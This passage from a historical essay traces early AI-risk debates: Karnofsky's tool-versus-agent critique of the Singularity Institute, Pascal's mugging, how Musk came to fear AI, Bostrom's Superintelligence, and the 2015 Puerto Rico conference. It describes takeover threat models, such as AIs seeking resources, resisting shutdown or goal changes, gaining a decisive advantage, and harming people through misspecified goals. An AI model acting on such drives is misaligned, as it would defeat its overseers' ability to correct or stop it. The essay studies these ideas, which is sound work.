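But Karnofsky replied that this wasn't quite his view. He thought the most likely future was one in which specialised AIs made the Institute's work obsolete before any general AI existed, perhaps by doing the same research much faster. He also considered it very possible that the whole discussion would look silly in fifty years, for reasons nobody could foresee. He gave most of the remaining probability to the Google Maps AI. Suppose, with invented numbers, that he gave the first two futures 60 and 30 per cent, and the remaining 10 per cent to general AI arriving first, four-fifths of it in the Google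 Maps form. The Institute's research would then matter in 2 per cent of cases. If Tallinn had persuaded him to lower the four-fifths to a half, it would have mattered in 5 per cent. So Karnofsky could have conceded much of the argument about Google Maps and still seen little reason to donate.

Each man thought the other's scenario depended on too many assumptions. Karnofsky suggested that their differences came more from philosophy and guesses about how people would behave than from computer science. Tallinn saw little value in analysing these differences further, because he thought the disagreement over the Google Maps AI was enough to explain why they valued the Institute so differently. He gave permission to publish the exchange and said they might meet in New York that October, when he was due to speak at the Singularity Summit.

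### Tools and agents

Karnofsky spent part of the next year looking for a better answer. He came to think that none of the Institute's supporters could explain why advanced AI would act in the world on its own, while friends in technical fields often found his alternative intuitive. In May 2012, he published *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* on Less Wrong, a discussion site for the community around Yudkowsky's writing, and made this one of his three main objections.

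He now called the two kinds of AI tools and agents. Both start by calculating which action would best achieve some aim, given the data they have. An agent then carries out the action, while a tool presents the calculation to a person, including the alternatives and the likely results. Four premises led him from this distinction to his doubts about the Institute:

1. A program can work out the best action without carrying it out.
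2. Its user can understand and check the report.
3. Its makers will mostly leave it as a tool.
4. The Institute's research would then be of little use.

Karnofsky relied on ordinary software to argue that planning could be separated from action. Watson, the IBM program that won the television quiz *Jeopardy!*, could speak its answers like a contestant or just list its best guesses with a score for each. Yudkowsky published a long reply with help from Shulman and the Institute's new executive director, Luke Muehlhauser. He thought Karnofsky was noticing only the software that talks to people. Computers reallocate memory without the user's approval, cars adjust their own fuel mix, and trading programs place orders within microseconds. These examples undermine the prediction that AI will usually come as a tool, but they don't show that a tool AI would be impossible to build.

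Yudkowsky also thought that Karnofsky had hidden the hard part inside the calculation. Karnofsky's sketch had the program score every possible action, but even Google Maps doesn't check every route. A general planner would have to decide which plans were worth examining, and to solve hard problems it might have to do original research and write new programs. Tallinn had suspected something similar in 2011, when he called the prediction function a rug with all the potential problems swept under it. Karnofsky answered by fixing the program's data in advance. If more data would help, the tool could recommend collecting it and wait for approval. That would remove one source of trouble but make the tool slower than a rival that fetched its own data.

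The Institute's reply is most convincing on whether the user can check the tool's report. Suppose a tool recommends a DNA sequence whose protein will cure cancer. Nobody can confirm by inspection that the protein will fold as predicted, so the user has to trust the tool or run a long series of tests. Asking for reports that people can understand creates a new problem, because the program must then choose reports by their effect on the reader. Yudkowsky borrowed an example from a commenter, in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to be rid of a disease. The tool's aim is badly specified, and without malice or trickery it reports that death is certain and near. The patient then commits suicide, which makes the prediction come true at no cost.

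Karnofsky replied in the comments that developers had repeatedly made complicated software understandable by building good interfaces. Yudkowsky pointed to the program that won Netflix's million-dollar prize for predicting film ratings. It blended 107 algorithms, and he said it would be hard to tell why it made any particular prediction. Karnofsky guessed that its makers had found ways to tell. Neither example is close to the case in dispute, a plan that no human could assess.

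Tallinn had argued that a tool might not stay a tool, because turning it into an agent takes only a simple loop and competing teams would be under pressure not to wait for a human between steps. Muehlhauser made the same point with a hypothetical in which six teams are careful and a seventh builds an agent that destroys the world. Karnofsky accepted that somebody might build such an agent to gain power, but he doubted that anyone so reckless would slow down to apply a theory of Friendliness. He thought the remedy was security that stopped people from launching unsafe agents. His reply disputed the Institute's proposed solution but did not rebut the danger.

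Tallinn had not challenged the last premise, but Yudkowsky said he would have. He argued that anyone building a safe tool would need people who could predict what an AI would do from its mathematics, and that the Institute wanted to train such people. He compared the idea that they could work only on agents to the idea that someone who analysed sales for an orange company could not do the same for bananas. In his first, brief response, under *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, he had conceded that tools might be somewhat safer than agents but denied that they were much easier to get right.

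Karnofsky was also troubled that the Institute had published almost nothing about tools before he raised the idea. Yudkowsky answered that the idea was far less obvious than Karnofsky assumed. Good had not proposed it, nor had Marvin Minsky or John McCarthy, two founders of AI research. The leading AI textbook had three and a half pages on the dangers of AI but did not mention tools as a solution. Other critics had also told the Institute that the solution was obvious, but each had proposed a different one.

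### The rest of the 2012 post

The other two technical objections were bolder. Karnofsky asked readers to imagine that the Institute had built what it believed was a Friendly AI, and that 100 of the world's most intelligent and qualified people had checked the proof. He still put the chance that switching it on would be catastrophic at more than 90 per cent. The proof might contain a mistake, or the programmers might have written down the wrong values. The AI might also misunderstand the world in a way that nobody would notice until it had begun to act. He argued that complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them first, and nobody could test this AI without switching it on.

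Karnofsky believed tools were safer, so he concluded that the Institute's work would raise the risk of extinction if it had any effect on that risk. Yudkowsky asked how anyone could be 90 per cent confident in advance that so many careful people would miss something. He had claimed that an AI built without a proof was certain to go wrong, but never that a proof guaranteed safety.

Karnofsky also thought there was a more than 90 per cent chance that the distinction between Friendly and unfriendly goals would turn out to be irrelevant. He argued that programmers judged Siri, Apple's voice assistant, by how helpful it was, so in practice they might never make an AI intelligent without also making it do roughly what people wanted. Specialised AI might also change the world so much before general AI arrived that theories from 2012 would be useless. Muehlhauser responded that the Institute didn't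 need to predict how AI would develop, because it wanted to train specialists who could follow developments and notice which research was becoming useful.

Critics often asked whether advanced AI was close enough to worry about, how powerful it would be, and whether it would attack humans rather than negotiate with them. Karnofsky conceded in passing that if these had been the only objections, he would have found the Institute's scenario likely enough to justify investment.

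The second half of the post dealt with the organisation. Karnofsky thought that a group making such important claims should have won better endorsements if it argued them well. He had heard Thiel and the inventor Ray Kurzweil cited as supporters, but he had seen neither publicly endorse the Institute's specific views, and he gathered from their talks that they disagreed with those views. He didn't mention Tallinn in this part of the post. Tallinn supported the Institute publicly and explicitly, but he was not an AI researcher and had told Karnofsky that he knew little about its research.

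Karnofsky was equally unimpressed by the Institute's achievements. Its staff and supporters seemed to believe they were unusually rational, and offered Yudkowsky's essays as evidence. Karnofsky had read most of the essays and agreed with nearly everything in them, but he compared them to enjoyable essays about what makes a good basketball player, which don't show that the writer can play. Essays like Yudkowsky's may have won Tallinn's trust.

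The Institute accepted much of this. Muehlhauser, who read a draft, said the complaints about its past competence were generally correct. In the comments he said he had fixed many of its problems by reading standard advice, including a beginner's guide to running nonprofits, and by phoning the Institute's advisers. Most of them told him that nobody there had ever asked them for advice. Yudkowsky wrote, "I didn't have the ability to run this organization", and said he had known it. Karnofsky had hoped the post might prompt reforms, and he counted Muehlhauser's openness strongly in the Institute's favour.

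Some donors may have been easier to persuade than the staff. A Less Wrong user reposted the organisational complaints as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute critique*. One commenter, who had often heard on the site that the Institute was a good place to give, said they were greatly persuaded. Another thought that most regular readers had held these views for some time.

### Pascal's mugging

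Many supporters told Karnofsky that even if the Institute was probably wrong and probably not very capable, the stakes were so high that a tiny chance of success made it the best charity in the world. He called this argument Pascal's mugging, a term from the Institute's own circle. The name alludes to the philosopher Blaise Pascal's argument that even a small chance of an infinite reward in heaven makes it sensible to believe in God.

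In a simple version, a stranger asks you for £5 and promises to use magic powers to save a trillion trillion lives if you pay. You think he is lying, but perhaps you can't be certain. If you give him a one in a trillion chance of telling the truth, the expected benefit of paying (the number of lives multiplied by the probability) is a trillion lives. If you lower the probability, he can promise more lives. Almost everyone agrees that you should keep your money, but it is hard to say what is wrong with the calculation.

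Karnofsky objected to acting on a probability that he couldn't estimate at all, where the only reason to keep it above zero was that people struggle to assign a small enough number. He didn't object to small probabilities as such. In a comment on GiveWell's 2010 post about the Singularity Summit, he wrote that he would pay to avert a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion deaths if he had good reason to trust the figures.

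He was answering Nick Beckstead, a philosopher who later worked for Open Philanthropy. Beckstead compared giving to voting. A voter in some American swing states has about a one-in-ten-million chance of deciding a presidential election, yet few people would liken voting in an important election to paying the mugger. A one-in-ten-million chance of lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point lowers that risk by one in a billion on average. With seven billion people alive, that equals seven lives, before counting future generations. Beckstead found it plausible that a lifetime of well-chosen donations could achieve this much. He added that people who can't name a probability can often still say that it exceeds some low threshold.

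Karnofsky answered that he couldn't comfortably set any threshold for the Institute's chance of success. His answer makes sense because a donor needs to estimate both the chance of a disaster and the chance that a particular group will prevent it. His reasons for taking the danger seriously supported a minimum for the first number but gave him no information about the second.

The Institute's leaders agreed with Karnofsky about the mugging. In February 2011, the staff told him that others might use the argument on the Institute's behalf but that they didn't use it themselves. Yudkowsky and Vassar also rejected it publicly, and Tallinn, with his double-digit estimate, didn't need it. Even so, Karnofsky believed for some time that this was his main disagreement with most of the Institute's supporters, because so many of those he met used the argument. They probably made the case less persuasive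 to him, since they used an argument he considered invalid to excuse the weaknesses that worried him most.

### What would have changed his mind

Karnofsky told Tallinn on 18 May 2011 that two things could change his mind. Somebody could persuade him on the substance, which was why he was having the conversation, or he could see "a broad enough consensus of people who ought to know better than I". He did not include trust in the community, which he had known for four years by then.

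In practice he didn't keep the two conditions separate. According to his later account for Open Philanthropy, he had doubted for years that AI would have to be an agent, but he gave the doubt little weight until about the middle of 2011 because he felt unqualified. He began to rely on it when it seemed to explain the experts' silence. By 2012 he thought computer scientists probably had a strong case against the Institute, and his best guess was that it concerned tools and agents. His technical argument therefore rested partly on his guess about the experts' views. If they were silent for some other reason, he would have to reconsider both, as he eventually did.

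Karnofsky set more specific terms in his 2012 post. He promised to read up to 50,000 words of authorised replies, and said that more impressive achievements or endorsements could also change his mind. Clear public statements from Thiel and Kurzweil supporting the Institute's arguments would have helped somewhat, he said. The Institute sent just under 14,000 words, with no new endorsements from AI researchers.

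Karnofsky thanked Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser for their thoughtful answers but kept his position. They had answered several of his objections by describing the Institute's mission more broadly, as training experts on the whole problem of AI risk. He thought a broader mission called for a more impressive team, because outsiders would find it harder to measure progress. Muehlhauser had listed Yudkowsky's essays, his Harry Potter fan fiction and the Singularity Summit as successes. Karnofsky had enjoyed all three but didn't think they were enough. He also wanted to compare the Institute with every charity that asked for money, while its defenders compared it with the few others that worked on AI.

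Karnofsky was more open to the cause than to the Institute. The post called reducing the risk of human extinction a promising area for philanthropy, and he had put it on the agenda of GiveWell Labs. Cari Tuna was among the people who commented on a draft. Karnofsky suggested that donors already determined to give use a donor-advised fund, an account that lets them commit money to charity before choosing a recipient. They could put "existential risk" in the fund's name and wait for a better organisation to appear.

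## What convinced Elon Musk, and how much of it was Bostrom's book?

In 2012, the year Karnofsky advised worried donors to wait for a better organisation, Elon Musk bought a stake in a company trying to build advanced AI. He later said he wanted to keep watch on it. The usual story of how Musk came to fear AI leaves out this purchase and starts in August 2014, when he recommended Nick Bostrom's new book, *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*, on Twitter. Entrepreneur's *Artificial Intelligence Has Elon Musk Deeply Concerned* (2014) inferred from his tweets that the book had clearly affected him deeply. Five months after recommending the book, he gave $10 million for AI safety research, which made the story seem more plausible.

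### Lunch at the rocket factory

The company was DeepMind, and its co-founder Demis Hassabis, a neuroscientist and former chess prodigy, interested Musk in it. Yudkowsky had introduced Hassabis to Peter Thiel, whose investment firm put about $2.25 million into DeepMind, according to *Ego, fear and money*, a New York Times investigation (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023). The firm had also invested in SpaceX, and Hassabis met Musk at a conference it organised. Tallinn says that Musk became interested independently of him, and this account doesn't contradict that. But Hassabis, who warned Musk, had reached him with help from Yudkowsky and Thiel, so Musk's case was not fully separate from the circle around the Singularity Institute.

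Hassabis then visited SpaceX's factory near Los Angeles and talked with Musk in the canteen. Musk explained that he wanted to settle Mars so that human consciousness would survive a world war or an asteroid strike on Earth. The biographer Walter Isaacson (2023), in *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI*, writes that Hassabis told him to add AI to his list of threats. Metz and colleagues write that Hassabis said the Mars plan would work as long as superintelligent machines didn't follow the settlers there. In both accounts Musk fell silent, and Isaacson writes that the silence lasted almost a minute. Musk soon invested in DeepMind, putting in $5 million by Isaacson's account, which broke his informal rule against investing in companies he didn't run.

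An interview Musk gave on 17 June 2014 is good reason to believe the Mars version. The business channel CNBC asked him about his recent investment in Vicarious, another AI start-up. He said he had invested there and in DeepMind to keep an eye on AI, which he thought might be dangerous, and wasn't really looking for a return. When an interviewer suggested that people could escape to Mars, he replied that the AI would chase them there pretty quickly. Musk was making Hassabis's point in public nine years before either account of the lunch appeared.

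Musk may have thought about dangerous AI before he met Hassabis. At Stanford in October 2015, he recalled that in college he had picked out AI as one of the few things that would most affect humanity, and he called it a double-edged sword. If he remembered correctly after two decades, Hassabis's contribution was to connect AI with a plan Musk already cared about. Musk saw Mars as insurance against other disasters, but it wouldn't protect people from a hostile superintelligence. After ten years of building rockets, he could see the force of this argument over lunch, without reading anything about recursive self-improvement.

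Hassabis was also looking for investors. He warned Musk about AI and then sold him a share of DeepMind, so his motives were mixed, though he and his colleagues seem to have believed that understanding the risks made them the right people to build AI.

### The quarrel with Larry Page

Isaacson writes that a few weeks after the lunch, Musk described DeepMind to Larry Page, the Google co-founder and an old friend whose house he often stayed at. Musk kept raising the danger in their late-night conversations, and Page dismissed it. At one of Musk's birthday parties in California's Napa Valley, Page called him a "speciesist", someone biased in favour of his own species.

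The accounts differ on which birthday it was. Isaacson puts the insult in 2013, as do Musk's lawyers in the *Complaint* (2024) that opened his first lawsuit against OpenAI. Metz and colleagues, whose sources included two of the guests, put it on the first night of a three-day party in July 2015. Musk himself told a jury in April 2026 that it happened in 2015, according to Roytburg's *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (2026).

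The complaint is weak evidence for 2013, because its drafters appear to have copied Isaacson. He had paraphrased Musk's side of the argument, and the lawyers put his paraphrase in quotation marks as Musk's own words, keeping an odd hyphen before "systems". Isaacson's order of events is also questionable elsewhere. He places the only meeting of DeepMind's safety council, of which Musk was a member, before Musk's conversation with President Obama in May 2015. Metz and colleagues, who spoke to three people familiar with the meeting, date it to 14 August 2015. The later date for the insult therefore looks more likely, although the two men could easily have had the same argument at more than one party.

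If the insult came in 2015, it can't be what first worried Musk, because he had already recommended Bostrom's book and paid for a research programme. Musk testified that his concerns crystallised in that conversation, but he was explaining why he helped to found OpenAI later that year. He may have been worried for years before the quarrel spurred him to act.

The quarrel was mostly about values. Page thought that if machines came to surpass humans, that would be the next stage of evolution, and a mind in a machine could be just as valuable as one in a body. Musk answered that he was pro-human. The Singularity Institute had built its case on the assumption that losing the world to machines would be bad, which Page rejected. He could have accepted every technical claim about superintelligence and still disagreed with Musk. So Musk is unlikely to have learned from Page that AI was dangerous,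 but he could have learned that one of the people most likely to control it didn't share his fear.

Musk's account of Page's position has become harsher. In Isaacson's account, Page asked why it would matter if machines became more intelligent than people. In court, according to Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections*, Musk said Page would be fine with AI wiping out all humans as long as the AI survived. None of these accounts includes Page's own version.

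### Fear or rivalry?

At the end of 2013, Musk heard that Google was about to buy DeepMind. He and Luke Nosek, a co-founder of PayPal, tried to raise money for a rival bid. During a party in Los Angeles, they spent an hour in an upstairs closet on Skype with Hassabis, and Musk told him that Page should not control the future of AI. Google announced the purchase in January 2014. According to a review of a 2026 biography of Hassabis, he chose Google mainly because it credibly promised enough computing power.

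OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, offered the 2026 jury a less flattering reading. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) describes his questions as implying that Musk worried more about safety whenever somebody else was in charge. The bid for DeepMind fits both that reading and Musk's own. But rivalry with Google doesn't explain why Musk bought a small stake in DeepMind in 2012, when somebody else was running it and Google had not yet bought it. By 2014 he may well have been motivated by both safety and rivalry, since a person who thinks a technology could end the world has a reason to want it controlled by someone he trusts, and that usually includes himself.

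Savitt also asked whether anybody except Musk had ever claimed that his meeting with Obama was about AI safety. The same question applies to the other events.

| Date | Event | Evidence besides Musk's later word |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Hassabis warns Musk at SpaceX | Hassabis spoke to Isaacson about the visit |
| 2012 | Musk invests in DeepMind to watch it | Musk gave this reason on television in June 2014 |
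| From 2012 | Musk and Page argue in private | None |
| Late 2013 | Musk tries to stop the sale to Google | The review of Hassabis's biography also mentions the bid |
| June 2014 | Musk calls AI potentially dangerous on CNBC | Recording |
| August 2014 | Musk recommends *Superintelligence* | The tweets |
| October 2014 | Musk warns audiences about superintelligence | Recordings |
| 2013 or July 2015 | Page calls Musk a speciesist | Metz and colleagues interviewed two party guests |

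Only the account of the private arguments with Page rests entirely on Musk's memory. Even without it, the 2012 investment and the CNBC interview show that he was worried about AI before he recommended Bostrom's book.

### From the Terminator to spam

Musk's explanations of the danger changed a good deal during 2014. Emerj, a company that publishes on AI in business, searched for all his public statements on the subject, and the earliest video it found dates from April. In it, the investor Steve Jurvetson joked with him about a cluster of SpaceX computers named Cyberdyne Systems, after the company that creates the murderous AI in the *Terminator* films. Musk mentioned *Terminator* on CNBC in June. He wanted to ensure good outcomes, but when the interviewers asked what anyone could do about it, he said he didn't know.

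On 3 August, Musk tweeted that *Superintelligence* was worth reading and that people needed to be very careful with AI, which he called "potentially more dangerous than nukes". In another tweet he hoped that humans were not just "the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence", but said this was increasingly probable. A boot loader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands control to the main system. The idea is similar to Page's view of humans as one stage in evolution, but Musk dreaded it.

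Musk read Bostrom's book early. Oxford University Press had published it in Britain in July, but according to ABC News' *What Elon Musk Says Could Be More Dangerous Than Nuclear Weapons* (2014), it was not due in American shops until 1 September. He could have seen an advance copy before the CNBC interview, but little in his answers suggests he had.

He sounded quite different on 6 October at a Vanity Fair conference, where he said that machine intelligence was advancing much faster than people realised, even in Silicon Valley. He said a superintelligence would be dangerous, particularly if it was capable of "recursive self-improvement", and talked about its utility function, the score that a program tries to maximise. If its goal was to get rid of spam email, he said, it might decide that the best way was to get rid of humans.

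The Christian Science Monitor's *Elon Musk spends $10 million to stop robot uprising* (2015) retells a similar example from Bostrom's book, in which people ask a superintelligence to make them happy and it implants electrodes in the pleasure centres of their brains. In both examples, the machine does what its makers asked, but in a way they never considered. The spam filter isn't hostile to people, unlike a machine in a *Terminator* film, which attacks them because it regards them as enemies.

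At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on 24 October, Musk suggested that AI might be humanity's "biggest existential threat" (Leaf, 2017, *Elon Musk Fears A.I*). He compared its developers to a man with a pentagram and holy water who is sure he can control the demon he is summoning. He also said he was inclined to favour some national and international regulation.

Between June and October, then, Musk picked up an explanation of how an AI could be deadly without being malicious. The timing suggests that he got it from Bostrom, but he was reading other things too. The Christian Science Monitor's *Will the machines take over* notes that he also recommended *Our Final Invention*, a popular 2013 book by the journalist James Barrat that covered much of the same material.

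### The argument of *Superintelligence*

The book's core argument is that the first superintelligence could easily be a disaster even if nobody intends one. This argument depends on three ideas.

The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. Bostrom used "intelligence" to mean skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends. One of his examples is an AI whose only goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines. Such an AI could be clever enough to outwit humanity and still use its skill to count sand, although people tend to assume that it would see the task as pointless.

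Some philosophers think that a fully rational being would recognise what is worth wanting, and would then want it. Bostrom's definition avoids this objection, because a machine that wasn't fully rational in their sense could still be very good at achieving its goals. The thesis is only about which combinations are possible, not which ones engineers will produce. It is therefore compatible with Karnofsky's remark about Siri, which was a guess about what programmers would do in practice.

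Page's view looks less attractive if the thesis is true. He imagined that whatever replaced humans would be at least as conscious and valuable as they are. An AI that counts grains of sand might be neither, and it could still replace humans. This is a better answer to Page than being pro-human, because someone with no bias towards their own species could accept it.

Bostrom used the term "instrumental convergence" for the idea that the same intermediate steps are useful for very different goals. These steps include acquiring resources, staying switched on, stopping people from changing the goal, and becoming more intelligent. The Singularity Institute had also made this point, and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro had made a similar case in 2008. Bostrom pointed out that even a machine with a modest task, such as making exactly a million paperclips, would have a reason to build more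 and more equipment to check its work. It could never be quite certain it had succeeded, because it might have miscounted or its memory might be faulty.

This reasoning applies best to a machine that pursues a single goal and never stops trying to improve the result. An AI that stopped once it was 99 per cent sure it had succeeded would have much less reason to take over the planet, although its makers would need a reliable way to build that in. Karnofsky's tool, which would report a plan and leave its user to act on it, was another way to avoid the problem. Bostrom discussed tools in a chapter on the different forms a superintelligence might take, and doubted that they were as safe as they looked.

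A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to let its holder dominate the world. Bostrom's historical example was the United States between 1945 and 1949, when it alone had nuclear weapons. In theory it could have used them to impose a world government and stop anyone else from building a bomb. It didn't, partly because people have scruples, disagree with their colleagues and dislike enormous gambles. Bostrom thought an AI might have none of these restraints.

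Whether one project can gain such an advantage depends on how fast AI improves. Bostrom wrote this as a ratio:

rate of improvement = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort going into making the system cleverer, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. When an AI does the research to improve itself, each gain in ability adds to that effort, so its progress speeds up unless the problems get harder just as quickly.

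The formula restates the dispute between Yudkowsky and Hanson more neatly but doesn't settle it, since nobody could measure recalcitrance either. Bostrom added a clearer link between speed and power. Suppose the leading project is six months ahead of its nearest rival. If its AI goes from human ability to far beyond it in a week, the rise is over before the rival's AI reaches human ability. If the same rise takes ten years, the rival stays close behind, and others have time to copy or steal the leader's ideas, as Hanson expected. Bostrom thought the rise would probably be explosive if it came.

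Together, these ideas lead to the warning in Bostrom's preface that humanity would probably get only one chance. The first superintelligence might be able to shape the whole future, might have a goal that no human shares, and would have a reason to resist correction. The argument is weakest in its assumption about how fast AI will progress. A reader who expects slow progress can accept orthogonality and instrumental convergence and still think that people will have many chances to notice what is going wrong.

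### An Oxford professor and a university press

Little of this would have surprised anyone who had read Yudkowsky's posts, and Bostrom cited him. But Tallinn had needed a homemade program to put those posts in order and most of a year to read them, whereas Bostrom's readers got a single volume with numbered chapters, definitions and endnotes. Yudkowsky wanted to teach a whole way of thinking, so he also wrote about quantum mechanics, evolution and the errors of human reasoning. Bostrom kept to superintelligence. He opened with a fable about sparrows who decide to raise an owl as a servant before working out how to tame one, and then went through the possibilities one at a time.

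Bostrom also hedged much more than Yudkowsky. In the preface he warned that many of his points were probably wrong and apologised for how often he had written "possibly" and "might". Yudkowsky's confidence had put off people like Karnofsky, who distrusted long chains of reasoning that nobody had tested. A cautious tone makes a sceptic more willing to keep reading, even though it doesn't make the reasoning any better tested.

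Bostrom was a professor at Oxford, and the university's own press published his book. University presses send manuscripts to outside scholars before accepting them. Their approval shows that specialists thought a book was worth publishing, but they may not have agreed with it, and hardly anyone could have checked this book's central predictions. Still, a newspaper or a government official could cite an Oxford professor without explaining who he was. The New York Times' *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots* (2018) described the book's effect on the discussion of AI as "outsize", while noting that some people considered it fear-mongering.

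Bostrom's academic standing does not seem to have mattered much to Musk. His tweet identified the book only by its title and Bostrom's surname, without mentioning Oxford. In January and February 2015, he twice recommended a long, funny introduction to superintelligence on *Wait But Why*, a blog illustrated with stick figures. Before that, he had taken the warning from Hassabis, who was building AI and had no standing as a critic of it.

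The University of Oxford also used Musk's name to vouch for Bostrom, its own professor. When Bostrom's institute won a grant in July 2015, the university's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) described *Superintelligence* as a bestseller that Musk and Bill Gates had endorsed. Musk had no expertise in AI research, but he was far more famous than Bostrom.

### What the book did for Musk

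If Musk had found a serious mistake in Bostrom's book, he would have had to give up his explanation of why a spam filter might kill people. He would probably still have been worried, because neither Hassabis's warning nor Musk's distrust of Page depended on Bostrom's arguments. Of the Singularity Institute's five claims, he already believed that superhuman AI was possible and that its goals might not be humane. His remarks about recursive self-improvement suggest that what he read in 2014 helped persuade him that superhuman AI could arrive suddenly, or at least gave him words for a suspicion he already had.

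He also recommended the book to other people, as he did in his tweet. He testified in 2026 that he used to talk about AI safety to "anyone and everyone", and that his brother told him it was a buzzkill. On television in June, he could offer viewers only *Terminator* and "I don't know", so a 300-page book by someone who had thought the problem through was obviously useful to him.

The best evidence that the book had a larger effect is that Musk's behaviour changed. Before the summer of 2014, he had responded to the danger by buying shares and trying to buy a company. Within six months of the tweets, he was giving money away. Perhaps Bostrom convinced him that the problem would be just as bad whoever owned the machines, so somebody had to find out how to control them. But Bostrom's main remedy was research, and the remedy Musk proposed at MIT in October was regulation. He may have got the idea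 of paying researchers from the people who approached him that winter.

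## How did a 2015 conference turn Musk's concern into research grants?

The idea of paying researchers probably came from Max Tegmark, the head of the Future of Life Institute. He contacted Musk after the tweet about *Superintelligence*, and they spoke by phone a few weeks later. Musk agreed to join the institute's advisory board, attend a conference it was planning and perhaps fund a research programme.

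The institute was only a few months old. Tegmark (2017), in *Life 3.0*, traces it to his New Year's resolution for 2014, which was not to complain about anything without seriously considering what he could do about it. He and his wife, Meia Chita-Tegmark, recruited Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who had run another nonprofit with him for a decade, and Viktoriya Krakovna, a Harvard graduate student. Tallinn offered up to $100,000 a year after an hour-long Skype call. The five celebrated the institute's incorporation that May. Its staff were volunteers, and it spent $22,410 in 2014, according to tax records in ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute*.

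### A meeting without journalists

Tegmark wanted to move the AI discussion "from worrying to working". Researchers who disagreed about how frightened to be might still agree on projects they could start immediately. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor and co-author of the standard AI textbook, helped volunteers collect ideas for such projects into a document for discussion at the conference. Tegmark hoped the document might also persuade someone to fund the work, since government agencies had given it almost no money.

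Tegmark first met Musk in person in October, after Musk had spoken for an hour about space exploration at an MIT symposium. Most of the press reported only Musk's remark about summoning a demon, which he had made in reply to a student. Tegmark concluded that journalists would look for divisions at a meeting meant to find common ground. So he barred them from the conference and imposed the Chatham House Rule, which forbids participants to reveal afterwards who said what. This privacy probably made it easier for AI professors to attend, because they could listen to Yudkowsky without appearing in news stories about killer robots.

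About 70 people met in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015. The programme in Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists Russell, the three founders of DeepMind and senior researchers from Google and Microsoft on the organising committee. Tegmark had telephoned many AI researchers because he needed enough well-known names to attract the others. He later admitted that he had regarded most of these researchers with respect and fear, as people he and his worried colleagues had to persuade.

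Only one of the five main sessions was about an intelligence explosion. Three others covered the economy, the law and the prospects for human-level AI, and one gave an overview of all these subjects. Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky's old opponent, sat on the economics panel. On Sunday afternoon, Bostrom, Tallinn and Musk spoke about an intelligence explosion, as did Bart Selman, a Cornell computer scientist who doubted that one was coming. Yudkowsky joined the panel discussion.

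### What the signatories agreed to

During the conference, Tegmark's team passed round an open letter, and almost everyone signed it. Russell, Tegmark and Daniel Dewey of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute had written the first draft. The letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, is mostly cheerful. It describes two decades of progress and raises the possibility of ending disease and poverty. The signatories recommended more research on making AI "robust and beneficial", and added that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". The letter mentions neither superintelligence nor human extinction, and Tegmark thought its most alarming word was "pitfalls".

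The signatories provided the kind of endorsement that Karnofsky had looked for and not found in 2012. Russell, his co-author Peter Norvig and the president of the main American association of AI researchers all signed, as did Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, the leading figures in neural networks. Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Muehlhauser signed too. More than 70 AI scientists and safety researchers had signed by 11 January, according to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), and thousands more people signed once the letter was public.

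But the signatories had endorsed very little of the Singularity Institute's case. Someone could sign while believing that superhuman AI was impossible, or that it would arrive too gradually to be a worry. The sentence about AI doing what people want implies that this won't happen automatically, which is a mild form of the Institute's claim about goals. The signatories fully endorsed only the claim that useful work could begin now, agreeing that there were "concrete research directions that can be pursued today". But this could mean research on self-driving cars, and a researcher could think such work worthwhile and still agree with Karnofsky that it was too early to study superintelligence.

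Selman, who contributed to the letter, read it in this narrow way. In Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015), he said that one purpose was to calm the hysteria about AI and draw attention to nearer problems, such as a mortgage company's software invading an applicant's privacy. He said people could worry about an AI takeover, but it was "not that big of a worry for us". He thought a few people might study the question, much as physicists calculate the effects of some cosmic catastrophe.

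The article mocked reporters who had turned the letter into a warning about murderous robots, and Tegmark called it his favourite of the hundreds he saw. Within days, Musk had announced his gift and said in a video that in some scenarios human civilisation would never recover, and the journalist had to add a correction. He admitted that he had underplayed the institute's interest in superintelligence, or perhaps underestimated how panicked Musk was.

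The letter's vagueness was useful because mentioning extinction would have put off people like Selman. Their support mattered, since a letter signed only by people who already feared extinction would have impressed few people. In the Future of Life Institute's *2017 Annual Report* (2018), Tegmark wrote that the letter had "merely" spoken "in vague terms" about keeping AI beneficial.

### When did Musk decide?

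In the 15 January announcement of the gift, reproduced in *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (Siegel, 2015), Musk said, "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important". He said he agreed with them and was therefore committing $10 million. The institute's press release that July went further, saying that seeing this widespread agreement "moved" Musk to pay for the programme (Kumar, 2015, *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*).

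Tegmark's account contradicts that version. On 27 December, a week before anyone at the conference signed the letter, he telephoned Musk on a bad line to Uruguay. "I don't think this is gonna work," Musk told him. He feared that a safety research programme would create a false sense of security, letting reckless developers carry on while only pretending to care about safety. Tegmark argued that it would be hugely valuable to make the subject respectable and get more AI researchers working on it. After the call dropped, Musk emailed to offer $5 million over three years, then asked whether they should make it $10 million.

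Tegmark has a stake in how this story is told, and he wrote it two years later. But he quotes the email, and the institute had no obvious reason to invent a story in which Musk nearly refused. If his account is accurate, the letter can't have been what first persuaded Musk to give. At most, it could have helped settle the amount, since Tegmark doesn't say when the possible $10 million became definite.

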